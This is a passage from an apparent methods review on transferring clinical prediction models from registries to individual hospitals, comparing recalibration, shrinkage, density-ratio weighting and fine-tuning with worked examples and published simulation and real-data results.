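| Method | What the hospital estimates locally | Shift it repairs | What it leaves wrong |
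|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept recalibration | One number | Baseline shift | Spread of risks, ranking |
| Intercept and slope recalibration | Two numbers | Baseline shift, and effects that are all too strong or too weak by one factor | Ranking |
| Two-step shrinkage | A correction to each coefficient, most of them zero | Baseline shift, and relationship shift that is clear in the local data | Differences too small to detect locally |
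| Pooling with weights | How closely each source patient resembles its own | Covariate shift, when the model's formula is wrong | Relationship shift, and baseline shift unless the model has a local intercept |
| Fine-tuning a neural network | Up to every weight in the network | Any shift, given enough local outcomes | Whatever a few outcomes cannot reveal |

*Learning from drops* gives the usual advice, which is to change a model no more than the problem requires. If the model still ranks patients well but its predicted risks are off, a hospital following this advice adjusts the level or spread of those risks. It re-estimates the effects of predictors only if they differ substantially from those in the registry.

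### Recalibration

Let z be the log-odds that the registry model gives a patient. Intercept recalibration adds one constant:

log-odds of the outcome = z + c

The hospital finds c by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients, with the coefficient of z fixed at 1 and c as the only unknown. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in-hospital child mortality* describes the procedure in this form. The fitted c makes the number of deaths the model predicts equal to the number that occurred.

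Suppose the registry model is z = −7.0 + 0.05 × age + 0.7 × heart failure, where heart failure is 1 or 0. A 78-year-old with heart failure has z = −7.0 + 3.9 + 0.7 = −2.4, which is a risk of 1 / (1 + e^2.4), or 8.3%. In the hospital's last 1,000 operations, the model gave roughly 700 patients a risk of 1%, 200 a risk of 6% and 100 a risk of 21%, for a total of 7 + 12 + 21 = 40 expected deaths. Sixty patients died, so the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio was 1.5.

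Adding 0.48 to everybody's log-odds raises the three risks to 1.6%, 9.4% and 30.0%, and the expected deaths to 60. The 78-year-old's log-odds rise to −1.92, which is a risk of 12.8%. The risk for a 50-year-old without heart failure rises from 1.1% to 1.8%. Both patients' odds rise by the same factor, 1.6, but the older patient's risk rises by 4.5 points and the younger one's by less than one point.

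With 60 deaths, even the single number c is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.76, so the 78-year-old's risk could be between 10% and 16%. With 300 operations and 18 deaths, the interval would include zero, which would mean no correction.

A shortcut uses only two event rates, setting c to the log-odds of the hospital's rate minus the log-odds of the source's rate. *Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* used it to adapt a model built on men of whom 45.6% had significant cancer to a cohort in which 24.5% did, which lowered every man's log-odds by 0.95. In the surgical example, with a registry rate of 4%, the shortcut gives c = 0.43 and predicts 57 deaths instead of 60. It is exact only if the patients who die have the same mix of characteristics in both places, and so do the survivors.

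Adjusting only the intercept is the wrong correction when the cause of the difference between the hospital and the registry affects some patients more than others. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* gives the example of an effective treatment that lowers the number of events. Re-estimating the intercept accounts for the treatment only if it changes the risk of low-risk and high-risk patients alike. If a hospital gives a protective drug mainly to its sickest patients, the model's high predictions need to be lowered but its low ones do not.

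Intercept and slope recalibration allows for that with a second number:

log-odds of the outcome = c + m × z

Statisticians call the fitted m the *calibration slope* of the ported model. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the model's high predicted risks are too high and its low ones too low, which is typical of a model that overfitted its training data. Fitting m corrects relationship shift only when every predictor's effect is stronger or weaker at the hospital by the same factor.

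Recalibrating a model's intercept and slope can make its predictions worse. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and compared ordinary regression methods with neural networks pretrained on millions of artificial data tables. For one of the networks, given 500 development patients and a 10% event rate, the average gap between predicted and true risk was 1.5 percentage points. Recalibrating its intercept and slope on 100 more patients widened the gap to 3.5 points. Recalibrating models built on 500 patients with data from 500 patients left the gap about the same or slightly smaller. But for most models built on 3,000 patients, even recalibration on 500 widened the gap by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

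In those runs the recalibration patients came from the same population as the development patients, so there was no shift to correct and recalibration only added error. Ebrahim also tested real data in which the event rate differed between populations. In a stroke trial the rate fell from 80% to 55%, and recalibrating on 500 local patients cut the gap (estimated here from outcomes) from 20–22 points to about 2. In sepsis data the rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, and the gap fell from 12–14 points to about 3. A hospital should therefore first check whether its O/E ratio is clearly different from 1. If it is, 500 patients are enough to help a great deal. If it isn't, recalibrating on 100 will probably do harm. More flexible corrections don't solve this problem, since a free-form curve did worst with both 100 and 500 patients.

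A hospital also has to recalibrate on its own patients. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission score at an urban academic centre in Tennessee and two mainly rural hospitals in its network. A standard sample-size formula called for about 15,000 to 16,500 patients to recalibrate at each rural hospital, but the hospitals had 3,187 and 905. Combining all three hospitals' patients met the requirement but gave almost the same correction as the academic centre's data alone, because that centre supplied 88% to 97% of the patients. Recalibrating on each rural hospital's own patients brought calibration closer to the ideal, but the results varied more from year to year. Duplicating local records to reach the required number worked at the larger rural hospital but not at the smaller one, where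 the correction probably overfitted.

### Local corrections to each coefficient

Two-step shrinkage starts where recalibration stops. In the first step, the analyst fits a model to the source data, which gives each patient a z. In the second, the hospital adds a correction δ for each predictor:

log-odds of the outcome = z + δ₀ + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + …

It chooses the δ's to minimise

(prediction error on local patients) + λ × (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + …)

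The penalty, weighted by λ, increases with the absolute size of each correction to the source model. It therefore sets most corrections to exactly zero, and a coefficient changes only if the local data clearly support the change. When λ is very large, only δ₀ remains and the method becomes intercept recalibration. When λ = 0, the hospital refits every coefficient. The data-enriched regression of Chen and colleagues also penalises differences, but it fits both populations at once. Here the hospital needs only the finished model from the source population, not the patients' records.

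Suppose the hospital in the example treats heart failure thoroughly before surgery, so that it adds less risk than it does in the registry. A correction of −0.3 to the heart failure coefficient would lower the 78-year-old's uncorrected risk from 8.3% to 6.3% without changing the risk of patients who don't have heart failure, whereas a single constant would change everyone's. The second step can also add a variable that the registry lacks, such as a frailty score. However, λ suppresses small real differences along with those due to chance. If 20 coefficients each differ a little, the method may correct none of them.

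Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, applied the method to diagnosis groups instead of hospitals. The source model covered 17 groups of intensive care patients, and each group in turn was the target. In a group with 954 patients and 75 deaths, a local-only regression had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.84 for both the source model and the corrected one. In the largest group, 8,512 patients with sepsis, the three scores were 0.83, 0.83 and 0.84. The corrections hardly changed how well the source models ranked patients, but they improved calibration. In the group with 75 deaths, the corrected regression did worse on the area under the precision–recall curve, which stresses finding the few patients who die. It scored 0.35, below the source model's 0.44 and the local-only model's 0.41, and its results varied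 widely between test sets. This was negative transfer on that measure, although the corrected regression had a higher AUROC than the local-only model in the same patients.

A hospital can shrink whole curves in the same way. The method in *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction* (2026) pulls the local curve for each predictor, such as risk against age, towards the curve in the source model. In a simulation where the source and target differed only in their general level of risk, recalibration corrected the level, and borrowing the shape of the curves gave a further gain. In another simulation, the source contained an interaction between predictors that did not exist at the target. When the local model had no interaction terms, it borrowed only the separate effects of the predictors. In two cohorts of breast cancer patients, the gains shrank as the local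 sample grew.

How quickly the gains from borrowing external data shrink as local data grow depends partly on the local model used for comparison. In *Calibrated Transfer Learning for Survival Prediction and Treatment Inference* (2026), a score from an external dataset, recalibrated on 100 local patients, had 8.1% less prediction error than an ordinary local-only model and 4.3% less than one with a penalty that kept its coefficients small. The advantage over the penalised model was 1.9% at 200 patients and almost nothing with more. A hospital with little data can get a good part of the benefit of borrowing by penalising its own model, without any external data.

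Refitting an entire model on a small sample can make its predictions worse. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested this on four surveys from 2017 to 2023. Refitting the score on 250 people from the new survey, of whom typically 19 to 27 had attempted suicide, lowered the AUROC by about 0.04 every time compared with leaving the score unchanged.

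Other methods that let a hospital's model differ from the registry model include a support vector machine from Lee and colleagues and the latent factor model of Lorenzi and colleagues.

### Weighting the source patients

The methods so far change the model after the source data have done their work. Importance weighting changes how much each source patient counts in the first place. The weight is the *density ratio*:

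w(x) = (share of target patients with characteristics x) / (share of source patients with characteristics x)

In the earlier example of a hospital in a retirement town, patients in their 80s made up 10% of the registry and 60% of the hospital, so each registry patient in that age group gets a weight of 6. Patients in their 60s and 70s get weights of 0.22 and 0.67. The weighted registry then has the hospital's age mix, and a straight line fitted to it correctly predicts the hospital's average risk as 8.6% instead of 7.2%.

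The price is a smaller *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 100,000 registry patients this comes to about 26,000, because the 10,000 patients in their 80s now have most of the total weight. A registry is still large after that reduction, but a source of 1,000 patients would shrink to about 260.

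Two common ways to make the weights less extreme are raising each one to a power between 0 and 1, and capping them at 1.

| Weighting | 60s | 70s | 80s | Effective registry patients | Average risk predicted at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (power 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 7.2% |
| Power ½ | 0.47 | 0.82 | 2.45 | 68,000 | 8.2% |
| Full (power 1) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 26,000 | 8.6% |
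| Capped at 1 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1 | 78,000 | 7.7% |

Weighting needs only the characteristics of local patients, not their outcomes, so a hospital could use it before recording any deaths. But because it adjusts only for those characteristics, it can't correct the model if patients of the same age have a different risk at the hospital than in the registry. Weighting helps only when the model's formula is wrong, and even then it can't fully correct the error. In the example, the fully weighted line gives patients in their 60s a risk slightly below zero.

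With many predictors, nobody can tabulate the shares. Analysts instead put the two datasets together and fit a *membership model*, a logistic regression that predicts which dataset a patient belongs to. The weight is then

w = P(target | x) / P(source | x) × (number of source patients / number of target patients)

The last factor cancels the difference in size between the datasets, so w again estimates the density ratio.

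Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues used this formula to pool source and target patients in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (2025). They gave every target patient a weight of 1 and capped source patients' weights at 1, because a weight of 6 would count one person as six and make the model look more certain than it is. The table above shows that the correction is far from complete with this cap. They also gave the target its own intercept, using the yes/no variable described earlier, to correct for baseline shift.

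They tested the weighting on Swedish heart attack patients, of whom 351 in 166,394 had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days. In one test, the source was 92,734 patients aged 18 to 80 and the target was 20,000 patients aged 57 or over. The capped weights added up to 44,283, so by this simpler measure the source counted as about half its actual size. The weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98, the best of the models compared. With 73,660 target patients, a local-only model had a better slope than the weighted model, 0.95 against 0.92. The unweighted pooled model had the highest AUROC in both tests, so weighting improved the predicted risks but not the ranking of patients by risk.

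In another test, every source patient was over 75 and every target patient was 75 or younger. Source patients were so unlike target patients that their weights fell almost to zero, and the pooled model was effectively the local-only model. This is a sensible way to fail because it protects the hospital from bad data, but it also means the source doesn't help when the populations differ most.

The best power for the weights depends on things the analyst doesn't know, such as how wrong the model's formula is. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose fitting 11 linear models, with powers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and averaging them. They choose each model's share of the average to minimize the gap between its predictions for target patients and those of the fully weighted model, which is nearly unbiased but noisy, plus a penalty for noise.

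In the simulations, the working model was a straight-line formula that left out curved terms and an interaction. With 50 to 200 source patients and noisy outcomes, the unweighted model did well because its bias was small relative to the noise. As outcomes became more predictable, stronger weighting did better. The blend stayed competitive throughout. When the formula was correct, the blend put increasing weight on the unweighted model as the sample grew.

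They then predicted birth weights in 2024 from American births in 2016. With 200 source births, the blend's squared error was on average 0.0005 above that of the best method in each run, compared with 0.0009 for no weighting and 0.0010 for full weighting. Full weighting was worse than none at every sample size they tried. The differences are small, and the method covers only linear models with a numerical outcome, so a hospital predicting deaths can't use it as it stands. Still, the results support the general caution that full density-ratio weighting, though correct in theory, is often a poor choice in small samples.

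### Fine-tuning a neural network

A neural network may have millions of weights, too many to correct one by one with a penalty that an analyst can inspect. Fine-tuning starts from the weights θ that the network learned on the source data and repeatedly moves them a little way in the direction that reduces the error on local patients:

new θ = θ − η × (rate at which the local error rises as θ increases)

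The step size η and the number of steps play the same role as λ in shrinkage. A few small steps keep the network close to the source model, while many steps let it fit the local patients, including their chance patterns. Analysts often freeze the early layers, which turn raw records into general features, and adjust only the last ones. Since any weight can change, fine-tuning can in principle correct any shift, including a change in ranking, but it can't separate a real local difference from noise. The hospital also has to hold back some patients to decide when to stop, which leaves fewer to train on.

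*Knowledge-guided Transfer Prediction In Underrepresented Populations* (2026) fine-tuned a recurrent network, a type designed for measurements over time, to predict outcomes for mothers and newborns in a new population. It guided the tuning with simple associations of the kind found in published studies. Fine-tuning beat the baseline for every outcome, even after the researchers flipped 10% of the outcomes behind those associations. But the source and target cohorts shared the same protocol, instruments and definitions, which the paper calls substantially easier than most real transfers. A registry and a hospital's electronic record rarely match so well.

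### A simulation of 2,592 scenarios

In real data, a hospital's true risks are unknown, and a difference between two methods may be due to chance. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true risk formula for both the registry and hospital populations, changes one part of it at a time, and tests each model on as many new patients as needed.

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, did this on a large scale. Their target population had an event rate of about 10%. Patients had up to 14 recorded predictors and one that affected the outcome but that no prediction model could use, as real patients would. The source population differed in one or more of these ways:

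- Covariate shift: the average of one predictor moved by 0.8 or 4 standard deviations, and others moved too in some runs.
- Baseline shift: the intercept rose by 0.9, which doubled the event rate to about 20%.
- Relationship shift: the coefficient of one predictor rose from 0.5 to 0.9, or that of the unrecorded predictor from 0.2 to 0.6.

They also varied the amount of data. The total was one, two or four times the minimum that a standard formula recommends for building a model, and the source supplied 25%, 50% or 75% of that total. This gave 2,592 scenarios in all. They ran each one 200 times and tested every model on 100,000 new target patients.

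The comparison covered seven models. One was a logistic regression fitted only to local data. Two recalibrated the intercept of a model fitted either to the source data alone or to the source and target data together. Two more recalibrated both the intercept and the slope of those same models. The last two were fitted to the pooled data with capped membership weights. One of them had a local intercept, and the other used the outcome as an input to its membership model.

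Under baseline shift, the borrowing methods' AUROCs differed by less than 0.001, and the local-only model's was 0.012 lower. Borrowing improved most on the local-only model when data were scarce. With no shift and the minimum total sample, it raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 and brought the calibration slope 0.24 to 0.40 closer to 1. With four times as much data, it raised the AUROC by less than 0.01 and brought the slope about 0.1 closer to 1. At that size, with a quarter of the patients local, the hospital's own data just reached the recommended minimum.

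Calibration did separate them. All the methods got the average risk about right, apart from the version that put the outcome into the membership model, which did not under baseline or relationship shift. The differences were in the slope. These are the results with all three shifts at once, using 15 predictors, four times the minimum sample and 75% source data:

| Method | Median calibration slope | Range covering 95% of runs |
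|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |
| Intercept recalibration, source model | 0.75 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Intercept recalibration, pooled model | 0.75 | 0.67–0.83 |
| Membership weights, local intercept | 0.81 | 0.69–0.93 |
| Intercept and slope, pooled model | 0.95 | 0.72–1.24 |
| Intercept and slope, source model | 1.00 | 0.74–1.29 |

With relationship shift, intercept recalibration was consistently somewhat wrong because the source model gave one predictor too much influence, which changing a constant cannot correct. Adding a slope corrected this in the median of 200 runs, but results varied enough that a single hospital could easily get a calibration slope of 0.75 or 1.25. Membership weighting fell between the two in both average error and variability. Without relationship shift, intercept recalibration and weighting had similar slopes, and both varied less than recalibrating the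 intercept and slope together. The exception was a shift of 4 standard deviations, where the membership weights fell to zero and left the local-only model.

Elayan and colleagues recommend membership weighting overall because a hospital seldom knows which shift it faces. That is reasonable for someone who has the source records. For a hospital that has only a finished model and expects a different baseline, the results support intercept recalibration nearly as strongly. The comparison did not include two-step shrinkage or fine-tuning.

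Two features of the design probably made borrowing look better than it would be in practice. The local-only model was an unpenalized logistic regression, which overfits small samples more than a penalized one would. The simulated relationship shift was also mild. The predictor whose coefficient went from 0.5 to 0.9 raised risk in both populations, so the source model still ranked patients well. No scenario had a predictor that mattered in one population and barely in the other, as age did in the hip replacement example. A simulation shows only what happens under the shifts its designers chose, and a hospital can't use it to find out whether its own shift is among them.

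The local-only model's median slope fell from 0.87 with no shift to 0.73 with all three shifts, even though its patients always came from the same population. This is probably because the researchers recalculated the minimum sample size from the mixed data in every scenario. The formula requires fewer patients when the source has more events and stronger effects, so the number of local patients fell too. Comparisons between methods within a scenario are still fair, but comparisons across scenarios mix the effect of the shift with that of a smaller sample.

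Elayan and colleagues also tested the methods on the Swedish heart registry, with the hospital in Lund as the target (6,718 patients) and the other centres as the source (159,903). At the registry's usual rate, Lund would have had only about 14 cardiac arrests. The local-only model had the worst AUROC and calibration slope. The two-number corrections had slopes close to 1 with wide uncertainty, as in the simulation. But heart attack care is fairly uniform across Sweden, which makes it a favourable setting for borrowing data from other hospitals.

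### The same methods on patients with lung disease

A companion study by Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease*, used real shifts instead of simulated ones. The researchers took a published model that estimates the five-year risk of death after a diagnosis of COPD, a progressive lung disease. They rebuilt it from the records of 55,593 patients in England diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012, then tested it on later patients. For each of the two regional tests, they first removed that region's patients from the source data.

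| Target patients, diagnosed late 2012 to 2014 | Number | AUROC | Calibration slope | Predicted survival | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 10,907 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 76% | 79% |
| London | 1,492 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 75% | 81% |
| North East England | 235 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 75% | 75% |

The model ranked patients equally well everywhere, and the spread of its predicted risks was about right. However, it overestimated risk by an average of 3 points across England and almost 6 in London. This pattern is baseline shift, which intercept recalibration is designed to correct. That method brought the average error close to zero in every setting and gave steadier slopes than the two-number version. It did no harm in the North East, where the model had no visible average error.

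In the North East, which had only 235 patients, the local-only model's AUROC, adjusted for overfitting, dropped to 0.73 and its calibration slope to 0.29, so its predicted risks were far too extreme. Membership weighting was better but still worse than recalibration (0.75 and 0.77), probably because it gave less weight to the source patients and relied more on the few local ones. The ported model did as well as any other without being changed. With so few patients, though, it could still be off by about 5 points either way, despite the agreement between 75% and 75%.

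In most of these tests, the researchers recalibrated and evaluated each model on the same patients, with a statistical adjustment for overfitting. This is a weakness because fitting a model's intercept to a group of patients almost automatically makes its average prediction match that group's average outcome. A fourth test avoided this problem by splitting the original data by date. The researchers adapted the models to the 16,525 patients diagnosed from 2010 onwards, then tested them on the patients diagnosed after that group. The unadapted model underestimated survival by 3.0 points and the adapted ones by 0.8 to 0.9. All the adaptation methods did about equally well, as did the local-only model, which by then had plenty of patients. The researchers caution that chance could explain part of the improvement. Still, the test suggests that setting the intercept from a registry's most recent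 years is an easy precaution when building a model from it.

It is less clear how local the correction should be. *Against reflexive recalibration* argues that there is no agreed definition of a "region", and that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. The COPD results fit this argument. A single correction for England would have left predictions for London's patients still too pessimistic, and a separate correction for the North East would have been based on 235 people.

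### Choosing a source model from published figures

A hospital without the source records cannot refit a model, but it can sometimes choose among several published ones. Clustering hospitals by their patients would require records from all of them. Bertsimas and colleagues tested a much simpler rule on their bowel cancer cohorts, in which the hospital uses the model whose cohort had the average five-year outcome closest to its own.

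Among patients who had surgery alone, 22% at Johns Hopkins were alive without recurrence after five years, against 62% in Graz. A model built on the Johns Hopkins patients had an average calibration error of under 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where outcomes were similar to those at Johns Hopkins, and nearly 35 points in Graz. Across all pairs of cohorts, calibration error tended to rise with the difference in outcomes (rank correlation 0.80 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy). For each of the five surgery-alone cohorts, the model from the most similar cohort had the lowest or second-lowest error.

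The rule is useful to a hospital that can only port a model. But the study compared models without recalibrating them, and intercept recalibration corrects a gap in average outcomes. A hospital that knows its five-year outcome well enough to apply the rule could also use the two-rate shortcut on any of the models, and might then do better to choose the one that ranks patients best.

Bertsimas and colleagues also used published figures to train models. They sorted each training cohort into eight bands of predicted risk and weighted the bands to match the risk distribution implied by a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. This lowered the average calibration error at other hospitals for 7 of the 10 training cohorts, by 5% to more than 50%, and left the ranking of patients about the same. Weighting for patients' characteristics as well usually did worse, probably because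 the earlier studies reported those characteristics inconsistently.

A model whose predictions match observed outcomes is not necessarily useful. In the low-risk Cleveland Clinic cohort, the Graz model was the best calibrated of those tested on patients treated with surgery alone, but it gave almost everyone a recurrence risk between 20% and 45%. Using it to decide who should have chemotherapy gave almost the same result as treating every patient.

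## Experiments that carried registry data to one hospital

In experiments with real data, researchers don't control how the registry differs from the hospital. They train several models on one dataset or both and compare them on hospital patients held out from training. A complete comparison includes a model trained only on the registry, a model trained on both datasets and a model trained only on the hospital's data. The hospital-only model is needed to tell whether the registry data helped.

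### Surgical registry models at a university hospital

Lee, Rubinfeld and Syed (2012), in *Adapting surgical models to individual hospitals using transfer learning*, fitted NSQIP to one hospital with a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates patients who died from those who survived. According to *Hierarchical Infinite Factor Models for Improving the Prediction of Surgical Complications* (Lorenzi, Henao and Heller, 2018), Lee and colleagues first fitted the machine to the source data, then refitted it to the target hospital's patients with a penalty for moving its weights away from the source values. This is close to two-step shrinkage. Lee and colleagues reported that the transfer significantly improved discrimination for deaths at the individual hospital. A support vector machine produces a score, not a probability, so the score would need to be calibrated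 before a surgeon could quote a risk to a patient.

Lorenzi and colleagues built a more elaborate model in 2016 to predict any complication within 30 days at Duke University's hospital from 75 variables. They modelled how all the variables vary together, assuming that a patient's recorded values x come from a small number of hidden factors f:

x = βf + noise

The table of *loadings*, β, states how strongly each variable depends on each factor. Duke and the national data have separate loadings, but both sets scatter around a shared average m:

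β(Duke) = m + Duke's own deviation

β(national) = m + national deviation

Duke's loadings therefore stay near the shared ones unless the data from Duke's patients support different values. The model treats the outcome as one more variable, so the fitted model implies separate regression coefficients for each population.

Lorenzi and colleagues first tested this on simulated patients with 70 variables and 20 factors. They compared it with a factor model that used one set of loadings for all patients, and with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets small coefficients to zero. The table gives the average AUROC on new target patients over ten runs.

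| Training patients, target + source | Separate loadings | One set of loadings | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 + 2,800 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 500 + 2,500 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 200 + 4,000 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The simulation favoured the new model because the data came from a factor model of the same form and the two populations differed a great deal, with deviations that varied as much as the shared part. Even so, the new model did no better than the lasso with only 200 target patients.

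On the real data it did worse. Lorenzi and colleagues trained on 110,000 patients, 10,000 of them from Duke, and tested on the remaining Duke patients, about 3,500. The model with separate loadings had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the model with a single set and 0.76 for the lasso. They suggest two reasons for the weaker result: the two populations overlapped heavily and differed only in particular places, and the variables were strongly correlated and mostly zero.

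Lorenzi and colleagues did not report a local-only model, so their experiment cannot show whether the registry data helped at Duke at all. They put complications at 15% of all operations, so 10,000 Duke patients would include about 1,500 complications, or 20 for each variable. A lasso trained on those patients alone might have done about as well without the registry.

The 2018 follow-up took Duke's older, high-risk surgical patients as the target and its other surgical patients as the source, with no registry data. Its new model let each population use its own subset of the hidden factors. In simulations with 50 variables and 1,000 patients, 400 of them from the target, the model had a mean AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the elastic net, a close relative of the lasso, and 0.72 for a lasso with separate slopes for each population.

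Lorenzi and colleagues then trained the new model on records of 60,000 procedures. On 4,876 procedures in older patients, its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.91 for death and four types of complication. They took similar accuracy in older patients and in all patients as a sign that the model had borrowed successfully. But they did not train a model on the older patients alone, who accounted for about 17,000 of the training procedures. They also did not run the lasso on the real data, although it had beaten their earlier model on such data. They compared the new model only with the rule Duke used to choose patients for a special clinic, which was based on age, number of drugs, other illnesses and similar facts. The model identified 91% of the patients who died, with fewer false alarms than the rule, which identified 35%. Since the rule was not designed to predict death, this comparison provides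 little evidence about borrowing.

### Deaths and long stays among Danish trauma patients

Millarch, Bonde and colleagues (2023) ran a much fuller comparison in *Assessing optimal methods for transferring machine learning models*. Their source was the 2017 file of the American College of Surgeons' trauma registry, with 979,008 patients. Their target was 1,534 patients received by trauma teams in two Danish regions from 2019 to 2021. These patients came from more than one hospital, though 96% were at top-level trauma centres. The models predicted death in hospital and a stay of more than two days, using only variables found in both datasets.

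Millarch and colleagues held back 307 Danish patients for testing, of whom 22 died and 215 had long stays. They trained the pooled models on the remaining Danish patients and about 50,000 Americans. To choose the Americans, they trained a classifier to distinguish Danish from American patients and kept the Americans it classified as Danish. The next table gives AUROCs for five types of model, four of them built from decision trees.

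| Type of model | Death: local-only | Death: ported | Death: pooled | Long stay: local-only | Long stay: ported | Long stay: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| AdaBoost | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.890 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| XGBoost | 0.937 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.951 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.877 |
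| Neural network | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.857 | 0.888 | 0.875 |

For predicting death, adding American data raised the AUROC in nine of the ten comparisons with a local-only model and left it unchanged in the other. The highest AUROC, 0.988, came from fine-tuning the pooled neural network on Danish patients. But the gains were small and the confidence intervals overlapped. The difference between 0.988 and the best local-only score, 0.974, could come from how the two models ranked just one of the 22 patients who died. All of these models did far better than TRISS, the standard trauma score, which had an AUROC of 0.853.

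A local-only model predicted long stays best, scoring 0.890, but a ported neural network scored 0.888. The random forest was the only model type whose local-only version clearly beat the ported one, and the neural network did better when ported, by a larger margin. These results are only weak evidence that length of stay depends on local practice.

Millarch and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that death rates are comparable between the two countries and long stays are not, but in their data death rates differed more. In the Danish data 7.9% of patients died, against 3.3% in the American data, a 2.5-fold difference in odds. Long stays occurred in 70% and 64% of patients, a 1.4-fold difference in odds. They may have meant that death is the same event everywhere, whereas discharge depends on policy. That is a reasonable argument about relationship shift, but it doesn't concern how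 often the outcomes occur.

The gap in death rates may be mostly covariate shift, because the Danish patients had worse injuries. The most severely injured quarter of Danes scored 20 or more on the Injury Severity Score, compared with 10 or more for the same quarter of Americans. The weights that the researchers gave to deaths and survivors in training imply that about 9% of patients in the pooled dataset died, close to the Danish rate. The gap therefore nearly disappeared once the classifier had picked out Americans who resembled Danes. This is evidence of covariate shift only if the classifier did not use the outcome itself, which is uncertain. The classifier also learned from all the Danish patients, including the 307 in the test set, which may have made the pooled results look slightly better than they should.

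Millarch and colleagues did not report calibration, so these results don't show whether the predicted risks were accurate. The yes/no predictions would not show whether the risks were all too high or too low, because the researchers chose each model's cut-off on Danish patients. At those cut-offs, the fine-tuned network flagged all 22 patients who died and 17 who survived. The ported random forest flagged 21 who died and 13 who survived, and the best local-only model on this measure flagged 19 and 8. Which model is best depends on how harmful a missed death is compared with a false alarm. For clinical use, Millarch and colleagues recommend calibrating the models and giving clinicians the probability.

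### When the same variable means different things

Variables with the same name in two datasets may not record the same thing. In the data of Millarch and colleagues, 0.3% of the Danish patients were recorded as smokers, against 18% of the Americans. The Danish figure is implausibly low, probably because smoking is rarely entered in the part of the record that the researchers used. If so, a model trained on the American registry would treat nearly every Danish smoker as a non-smoker.

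Eckert's doctoral dissertation, *Adapting Trauma Outcome Prediction Models to Individual Facilities using Transfer Learning* (2023), shows how much such mismatches can matter. It has 30 target hospitals, while most experiments have one. The targets were mid-level (level II) American trauma centres drawn from a registry, the National Trauma Data Bank. Unlike the NSQIP file, this registry let researchers follow each hospital from year to year until 2016. The source was eICU, a database of electronic records from intensive care units at 208 hospitals, with 6,720 injured patients, of whom 499 died.

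Each centre had between 119 and 1,439 intensive care patients in 2014 and 2015, of whom between 8 and 140 died. Eckert built separate models for every centre and tested them on that centre's 2016 patients. Across all centres, there were 9,045 of these patients, and 921 died. The method fits a logistic regression to the eICU patients and half of the centre's own, which amounts to pooling. Local patients made up only about 10% of the pool at the largest centre and less than 1% at the smallest. Theory suggests that such a model will be close to a ported one.

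Eckert scored the models by F1, which combines the share of deaths that a model flags with the share of flagged patients who die. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the harmonic mean of the two shares, so a model needs both to be high. The averages over the 30 centres were:

| Training patients | Variables | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The centre's own | All in the registry | 0.34 |
| The centre's own | Five from a standard trauma score | 0.29 |
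| The centre's own | Those shared with eICU | 0.27 |
| eICU and half of the centre's own | Those shared with eICU | 0.33 |
| eICU and half of the centre's own | All from both, with gaps filled in | 0.32 |
| All level II centres in the registry | All in the registry | 0.40 |

Pooling with eICU beat the local-only model that used the same shared variables at 24 of 30 centres, but it beat the best of the three local-only models at only 12. Much of the difference probably comes from the Injury Severity Score, which the registry records and eICU lacks. A centre that pooled with eICU gained several thousand patients but lost this score, one of its best predictors. The median score in the training data was 10 among survivors and 21 among patients who died.

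Eckert tried to keep both the eICU patients and the severity score by giving each of those patients the centre's average score. But a model can learn little about severity from a column with the same value in almost every row. Eckert found that filling in the scores this way generally weakened the link between the registry's own variables and death, and the models did no better than those limited to shared variables.

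The last row of the table is the closest to a hospital borrowing from a registry it belongs to. Eckert added it after the main results were disappointing. The model learned from every intensive care patient at level II centres in the registry, with all the registry's variables and one set of definitions, and it had the highest F1 at 16 of the 30 centres. The experiment is therefore evidence for borrowing from a matching registry and against borrowing from a mismatched source.

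Several definitions differed between eICU and the trauma centres. At the trauma centres, Eckert counted discharge to a hospice as a death, which added 199 patients to the total of 1,518, but in eICU only actual deaths counted. Ventilator use covered the whole stay at the centres but only the first day in eICU.

The clearest pattern concerned patients who came from another hospital. Grouping Eckert's results by how common such patients were gives:

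| Share of patients from another hospital | Centres | Centres where pooling with eICU beat every local-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 7 | 6 |
| 10% to 29% | 12 | 6 |
| About 30% or more | 11 | 0 |

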